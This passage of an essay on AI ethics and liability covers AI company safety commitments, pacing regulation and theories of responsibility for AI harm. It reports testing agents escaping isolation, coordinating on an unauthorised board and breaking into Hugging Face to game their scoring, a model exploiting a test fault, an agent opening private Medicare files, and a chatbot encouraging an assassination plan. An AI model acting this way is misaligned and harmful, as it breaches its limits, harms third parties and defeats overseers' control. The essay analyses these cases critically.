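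In late 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had written about the dangers of AI for years, faced a choice like George's. He left a charitable foundation to help Anthropic design the character of its AI system, Claude. He thought that the technology had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company had an adequate plan for making it safe, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He joined anyway because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. He also thought, without much confidence, that Anthropic did more good than harm, because a leading company can set good examples, reveal evidence of danger and support regulation. He argued that his own work there might be good even if the company did more harm than good.

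That last point seems right. A nurse who treats prisoners in a cruel prison isn't necessarily responsible for its cruelty, but she has to be sure she isn't making the prison run more smoothly or look more respectable. Carlsmith acknowledged that safety researchers can similarly lend an AI company too much credibility.

Critics said he should at least refuse shares in the company, because owning them would cost him money if he ever concluded that its work was too dangerous to continue. He accepted the shares, partly to give some of the money away, and said he might give them up later. The critics have a good point, even if his intentions are excellent. Both his decision and Amodei's depend on forecasts that outsiders cannot easily check, and a financial interest is a reason to check them more carefully. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes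 the same tension in Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public while warning people about AI.

### A promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it no longer promises to do so when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

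This rule restates the replacement argument, and it makes sense for one company, since a pause achieves little if an equally reckless rival immediately takes the lead. But suppose two companies are level, and each discovers that its next model is unsafe. Each would pause if it were well ahead, but since neither is, both continue, and each can truthfully say that the other left it no choice.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. The evaluators would let each company confirm that the others were keeping to the agreement. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that taking another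 year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Altman agreed about the need to slow down.

Amodei still rejects a halt, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Carlsmith, too, thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out on its own. One of his critics asked what conditions would call for that. Without an answer, people outside the company cannot tell whether the time has come.

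Amodei and those who want to stop AI development altogether can both claim Weber's ethic of responsibility. Amodei can argue that a careful company that stayed out to keep its conscience clear would be responsible for letting a careless one win. His opponents can argue that anyone who joins a race should expect competitors to speed up, and is responsible for that too. Weber's ethic doesn't settle which forecast is right, but it does rule out some excuses. A developer whose own system causes a disaster can't blame the Chinese government for forcing him to compete, and a campaigner who secures a ban can't blame nature for the deaths of patients waiting for a cure.

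Each side also has people closer to the ethic of conviction, such as the engineer who will build powerful AI whatever the evidence shows, and the one who resigns only to avoid complicity. But resigning can also have consequences. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits one researcher's departure from Anthropic, and his public explanation of it, with bringing safety worries into the mainstream. Someone who resigns because he expects that effect is acting on a forecast, as Amodei is.

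### What governments should do

Only a government can make all the companies in a country slow down together. If a law reduced each company's risk in the earlier example to 4%, the total risk would be 1 − (0.96 × 0.96), or about 7.8%. Neither company could then use the other as an excuse. Regulation would also give the public some say over risks that a few executives now choose for them.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when AI above a given level of ability is developed in a country or worldwide, and suggests it may be good to start with American rules before seeking an international agreement. Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. In January, his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* had asked for any intervention to be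 as surgical as possible.

The main argument against restraint is that a country's law doesn't bind foreign companies. Suppose the two American companies slow down, which lets a foreign company with a 15% risk catch up when it would otherwise have been too far behind to matter. The total risk is then 1 − (0.96 × 0.96 × 0.85), or about 22%, which is higher than with two careless companies and no law. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold China back. If each government believes that the other will never stop, it has the same reason to continue as the two companies that were level.

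Other objections are that a law delays benefits as well as dangers and may entrench the large companies that helped to write it. Legislators are also slow, as Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, so a test that made sense when they drafted the law may be useless by the time it applies. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. For example, if a law banned training large models but let companies keep buying chips, it might only postpone the race and make it faster when it resumed.

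Both supporters and opponents of restraint should have to justify their position. Supporters need to show that other countries would join, or that their own country's lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic thinks a pause would require the leading companies to take part and a credible way to verify that they had, and it has pointed to nuclear missile treaties as a loose model. Opponents need to show that their rivals really would continue, rather than assume it because it is convenient. A government that leaves the companies alone has also chosen a policy, so its officials must answer for the results they could foresee.

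On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Its defenders can argue that a voluntary agreement can start at once, and that no law forced OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra that same month. But seven months before the signing, Anthropic withdrew a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy when keeping it would have meant falling behind, a precedent critics can cite. The officials who chose to rely on the accord could therefore foresee that a company might do this again, and they should be able to say how they will respond if one does.

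## Who answers for AI harm that nobody intended

When an AI system causes harm, its makers can often say that nobody intended it. They may add that so many people worked on the system that each contributed little. Officials used the second excuse long before AI makers did. Georgina Dufoix, for instance, spoke of a long chain of people who had underestimated the risk from contaminated blood.

### Many hands

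Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole organisation, and Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. Suppose a vaccine kills people because a clerk in the health ministry threw away a safety notice, and two doctors noticed but said nothing. Blaming only the minister lets the doctors off, and blaming the whole ministry fails to distinguish them from staff who had no part in the deaths. Thompson would first ask whether each person helped to cause the harm and whether she has an excuse.

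Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, added that whether individuals can be held responsible depends largely on how the harm is described. Perhaps no individual caused all the environmental damage from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but investigators may be able to find the people who left out the usual safety precautions. An executive can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know a particular crew would skip a procedure, because competent executives expect some crews to do so.

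Thompson admits that this approach has a limit. Even after investigators have given everyone a share of the blame, the shares together may account for much less than the whole disaster. He therefore wants governments to appoint particular people to look for faults in how an organisation works, so that the public knows whom to blame if the faults aren't corrected. He criticises the commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately blaming no individuals. The commission reported that "information was not shared", which did little to show whose job needed to change.

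The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to computing in 1996. Her examples included the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, partly because of software faults. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) list the four barriers to accountability that she had identified. Many people contribute to a program, developers dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs", people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

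AI has increased the number of people who may contribute to a harm. One company may supply the data for a system, another train it, a third adapt it and a fourth sell it, all before a customer uses it. In such cases there are at least plenty of people to question, but a more radical worry is that none of them is responsible.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that machines which learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument goes roughly as follows:

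1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that learns.
3. The machine is not responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Matthias thought society had to either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas could not close.

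Premise 1 resembles the control principle, which is plausible about blame but doesn't settle who must explain a harm or repair it.

Premise 2 also proves less than it seems to. Nobody can predict whom a tiger will bite, but people know enough not to take one to a playground. Similarly, a developer who can't predict what his system will do knows that he can't, which is a reason to test it for longer or keep it away from anything important. If he ignores this and somebody gets hurt, he is to blame for releasing it. The harm is nobody's fault only if releasing the system was reasonable and everyone took proper care. The developer is then in much the same position as Williams's blameless lorry driver, so the problem isn't specific to machines that learn.

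### Hilbert's die

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, attacks premise 2 in more detail. He argues that every AI system pursues a goal that some person chose, and that people make further deliberate choices at each later stage. He sorts these choices into five levels. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, they might be:

- Objective: investors and developers decide what the system should learn to do, such as give answers that people rate highly.
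- Training: the developer selects the data and corrects the system's behaviour.
- Deployment: a health company offers the chatbot to patients, with or without warnings.
- Use: a patient asks a question, and perhaps ignores the warnings.
- Duty of care: the people who run and use the chatbot watch for harm and put it right, or fail to.

A bad choice at the first level can do harm that nobody wants. Hilbert mentions a widely used health-care program whose designers treated patients' past costs as a measure of how much care they needed. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the program offered them less help than it offered equally ill white patients.

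Hilbert compares an AI system to a die to explain how its maker can be responsible for results he can't predict. If a die has only one face, its maker knows how it will land. The maker of an ordinary die doesn't, but he chose to give it six equally likely faces. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row causes some damage. Hilbert puts the chance of this at 0.01%, which is about right for one particular number, but the chance for any of the six is about 0.08%. If a million customers each roll the die five times, the maker should expect about 770 cases of damage. Like the minister who knows that ten people will die but not which ten, he can't say who will suffer it.

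A chatbot's developer chooses how to train it and can find out roughly how often it goes wrong, but doesn't choose what it writes to a particular customer. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates to be 630,000 people. Many of them would presumably be ill anyway, but if ChatGPT makes some of them worse, OpenAI can't say it had never thought about such users.

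Hilbert suggests that a clear warning might shift responsibility from the maker of the die to the person who rolls it. That seems reasonable if that person is the one harmed, but it doesn't address harm to a passer-by who never saw the warning and didn't choose to play.

Hilbert's title is slightly misleading, because his theory relies more on foresight than on intention. Everyone at the five levels acts on purpose, but so do makers of kitchen knives, and they aren't responsible for most stabbings. The maker of the die is responsible because he could foresee the damage and could have made a safer die. Hilbert more or less accepts this when he says that liability depends on whether people's decisions made a *category* of harm foreseeable, and doesn't require anyone to have intended the particular result.

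Someone who agrees with Matthias could reply that anything is foreseeable if the category is wide enough. "This system will do something bad" is a safe prediction about almost any system, but a developer can't act on it. The best answer is that the category has to be narrow enough to suggest a precaution. "This chatbot may encourage a suicidal teenager" is narrow enough, because a developer can test how the chatbot responds to such teenagers before releasing it. Hilbert's argument therefore works only for familiar kinds of harm. If no competent developer would have imagined a kind of failure, Matthias may be right that nobody is to blame for it.

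### Responsibility without intention

The philosopher Luciano Floridi rejects premise 1. In "Faultless Responsibility" (2016), he considers harm that results from many people's actions, each harmless by itself. He proposes that everyone who causally contributed should, by default, bear full moral responsibility for the result, whatever they intended. He took this idea partly from strict liability and partly from the way engineers train neural networks, where an error in the output leads to corrections back through the network. His aim is to get everyone to do better next time, which he treats as separate from finding out who was wicked.

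Suppose ten companies each supply part of a system that will do $10 million of damage unless one of them makes a change costing $2 million. If each expects to answer for a tenth of the damage, or $1 million, none of them has a financial reason to make the change. If each expects to answer for all of it, they all do. (They had better talk to one another first, since ten separate changes would cost $20 million.)

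As a theory of blame, this would be much too harsh, because it would also blame the company that supplied the electricity and a victim who forgot to update her computer, since both contributed causally. Floridi allows exceptions to his default, but deciding who should get one requires asking what each person could have known and done, which brings back the questions in premise 1. His proposal is more convincing as an account of who should help prevent the next accident, because even a blameless supplier may be able to fix something easily.

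*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way round premise 3. It imagines an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own computers and is still running years after its owner has died. If the system then does harm, the victims have nobody to sue. When a ship's owner is out of reach, a court can seize the ship and sell it, and the paper proposes letting courts treat ownerless AI systems in a similar way. This wouldn't imply that the system deserves blame, any more than a ship does. But victims would get money only if the system had some. If the rule also covered systems with known owners, a company could avoid paying victims by giving its riskiest work to a system with no money.

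### Are some gaps welcome?

John Danaher accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps but denies that this is always bad. In "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022), he considers choices in which every option wrongs somebody. Whoever has to choose may suffer for years, and others may condemn her for something she couldn't avoid. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare her this. The Seattle citizens who decided which patients would get kidney dialysis, for example, might have welcomed such a machine.

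However, somebody would have to decide whether the machine should take a patient's age or children into account. The designers would then be making the tragic choice once for thousands of patients. This could be an improvement, since they can take months to decide and publish their reasons, while a doctor may have only until the morning. But the family of a patient who misses out should still be able to ask somebody why. Danaher's argument is a good reason to spare people guilt, but a much weaker reason to excuse them from explaining their decisions.

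His argument also applies only to tragic choices, and many AI accidents involve nothing of the kind.

### Hugging Face and Medicare

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably behind it.

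METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly a way of finding out how the test was scored.

It would have been hard to foresee that hundreds of agents would cooperate like this, but it was not hard to foresee that an agent might cheat. OpenAI itself had reported in 2024 that an earlier model, o1, got the answer to a hacking exercise through a fault in the test setup instead of solving it as intended. Hilbert describes an incident that matches the one at Hugging Face, and says the operator had disabled safety controls and given the system no goal except a good score. A company that does this should expect the system to find unwelcome ways of raising its score, and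 should make sure that it can't reach other people's computers in the process.

Matthias's argument therefore doesn't excuse OpenAI. Nobody could have predicted which company the agents would attack, but people at OpenAI chose the goal, switched off the safeguards and were supposed to keep the agents contained. Hilbert goes further and says that whoever sets a system's goal is more responsible when the system pursues it in an unexpected way. That seems wrong about blame, since real surprise normally reduces it. Floridi's default would make even Hugging Face responsible if a weakness in its computers had contributed to the harm. It seems odd to start by holding a victim responsible, though Hugging Face would have reason to fix the weakness. Danaher's argument doesn't apply, because OpenAI could have postponed the test.

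OpenAI acknowledged its agents' part in the attack, published a technical report and paused some of its training for two weeks. This was much better than only denying guilt. But "OpenAI" is also a collective, and Thompson would want to know which people approved the test and who was supposed to monitor it. Hilbert says the campaign lasted four and a half days and left a record of about 17,600 actions, so there was time for somebody to notice. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation.

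In another incident in 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. If the files were easy to reach, the organisation that keeps them should also explain why. That would not excuse OpenAI, because someone who finds a clinic's door unlocked is still not entitled to read the files inside. A developer whose agents roam the internet can foresee that they will sometimes come across unprotected private files, even if nobody could have guessed that Medicare's would be among them. That risk is specific enough to guard against by making agents stop and ask a person before they open anything that looks private.

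### Whom experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is responsible for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk, such as fraud, cyberattacks and unemployment. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

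The experts rated seven groups on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the study treated as one group. Members of the public affected by AI had a median of 2 or 3 for most risks. The experts also rated how vulnerable each group was, and they rated the affected public and AI users highest, with 4 or 5 for nearly every risk.

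Saeri and colleagues counted ratings as a consensus only if at least 90% were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. The experts' ratings of general-purpose developers met this standard for most risks. They disagreed more about groups with moderate responsibility.

These experts may worry about AI more than their colleagues do, since some volunteered, and 79% came from Europe or North America. More fundamentally, expertise in AI doesn't settle who ought to bear responsibility. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement about this is largely about values.

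Their definition of responsibility also combined how far a group should take the lead, how able it is to act, and how much it contributes to the harm. A regulator might get a 5 because it has the power to prevent a harm, and a developer might get one because its product causes the harm. The ratings therefore support giving both a duty to prevent harm, which is role responsibility in Hart's sense. They don't show who should take the blame or pay after something has gone wrong.

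### Suing for negligence

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that a developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of damage. A victim who succeeds can recover her full loss. But Hilbert points out that proving what went wrong inside a model with billions of parameters takes expert help and may require access to the developer's systems. He would have courts presume that a system was defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, and require the developer to prove that it took adequate care.

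Autonomous systems make it even harder to identify who was careless. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates other agents, which copy a vast amount of protected material. The victims can't sue the agents, the user made an innocent request, and the developer sold a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat the system's observable goals, ability to predict results and safety features as evidence about the people who built and used it.

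Since January 2026, a California statute has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in civil court by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. So the responsibility gap is not an excuse in itself in California, but defendants can still use Matthias's point about prediction to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Foreseeability also mattered in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued the makers of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to it, killed himself. The judge let most of her claims go ahead and accepted at that stage that releasing the chatbot could have created a foreseeable risk. Hilbert reports that Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided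 whether they had been careless.

According to Hilbert, the jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case about the design of social media, found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" and awarded punitive damages. The companies could not rely on their legal protection for what other people post, because the claim was about features they had designed themselves, such as beauty filters.

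Hilbert thinks rulings like these are converging on his theory, but some decide less than he suggests. For example, he says *Mobley v. Workday* held a company liable for AI software that screens job applicants, but the 2024 ruling only allowed the claim to proceed.

### Strict liability and the European directive

Strict liability costs a developer more than negligence does because it doesn't depend on fault. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of damage, and a $3 million precaution would reduce the chance to 4%. The precaution prevents an expected loss of $6 million, so omitting it would be negligent by Hand's formula. If the law requires only reasonable care, a sensible developer pays the $3 million, and the remaining expected loss of $4 million falls on the victims. Under strict liability, the developer bears that loss too, so its total expected cost is $7 million.

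The difference can determine whether the company releases the system. If it expects to earn $5 million from the system before these costs, it will release it under negligence but not under strict liability. Not releasing it is the better result if the system's total value to everyone is only $5 million, but a bad one if the system is worth another $10 million to people who pay nothing for it, such as patients who benefit from a discovery that researchers made with its help.

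The European Union has chosen limited strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Judges must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

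Foreseeability still matters as a defence, because a company normally escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. Developers will still have to pay for some defects they took reasonable care to avoid, and for the insurance and record-keeping this liability requires.

A directive of this kind would have done little for the victims of either OpenAI incident. It compensates only individuals, so it would not have helped a company like Hugging Face. It covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but not a breach of privacy alone, which European law deals with separately.

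In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presume in some cases that a developer's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Developers avoided another set of rules, but victims whose losses fall outside the product directive must mostly rely on national law, often without similar disclosure rules or presumptions to help them prove their case.

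Victims get little from either negligence or strict liability if the developer goes bankrupt, and it is often unclear which company did what. Hilbert therefore suggests pooled funds, like the one that compensates Americans for vaccine injuries, or compulsory insurance, like that of nuclear power companies. He would use them in addition to lawsuits against people at fault.

### Crimes without a criminal

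American law makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A student who broke into Hugging Face to improve her exam mark could go to prison. But the law doesn't recognise AI agents as persons who can commit crimes, and if nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to break in, nobody there committed this crime either.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in English law. A man told a chatbot that he planned to assassinate the queen, and it answered, "That's very wise." Police later found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him. Krook thinks a person who had given the same encouragement would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and the law doesn't regard a chatbot as having a mind that could form that intent.

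Krook worries that criminals could use an AI agent to divide a crime into errands that each look innocent, so that none of the people it hires knows enough to be guilty. AI agents can already hire people online to run errands. In February 2026, one advertised for somebody to bring its user a cold Pepsi in Barcelona. Krook would make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. He also proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where the risks are common knowledge, and for developers whose systems cause serious public harm.

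Making users and developers pay for harm without proof of fault can be fair, but convicting them without it is harder to justify. A conviction is a public judgment that someone did wrong, and it may lead to prison. An offence that requires recklessness would be fairer. It could apply to a manager who ran a test knowing that agents might escape and without good reason to think the barriers would hold, but it wouldn't apply to a colleague who had checked the barriers carefully and was unlucky.

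Even a fair criminal law would do little for someone whose private file was opened by an AI agent but who lost no money. She mainly needs to know what the agent saw, whether any copies remain and what the company has changed, and a trial may not reveal this. Many countries, including Australia, already require organisations to notify people of serious breaches of their personal data. A government could put the same duty on a company whose agent opens somebody else's files, and let an independent investigator see the company's records. The company would bear the expense and some embarrassment, but nobody would first have to prove what it intended.
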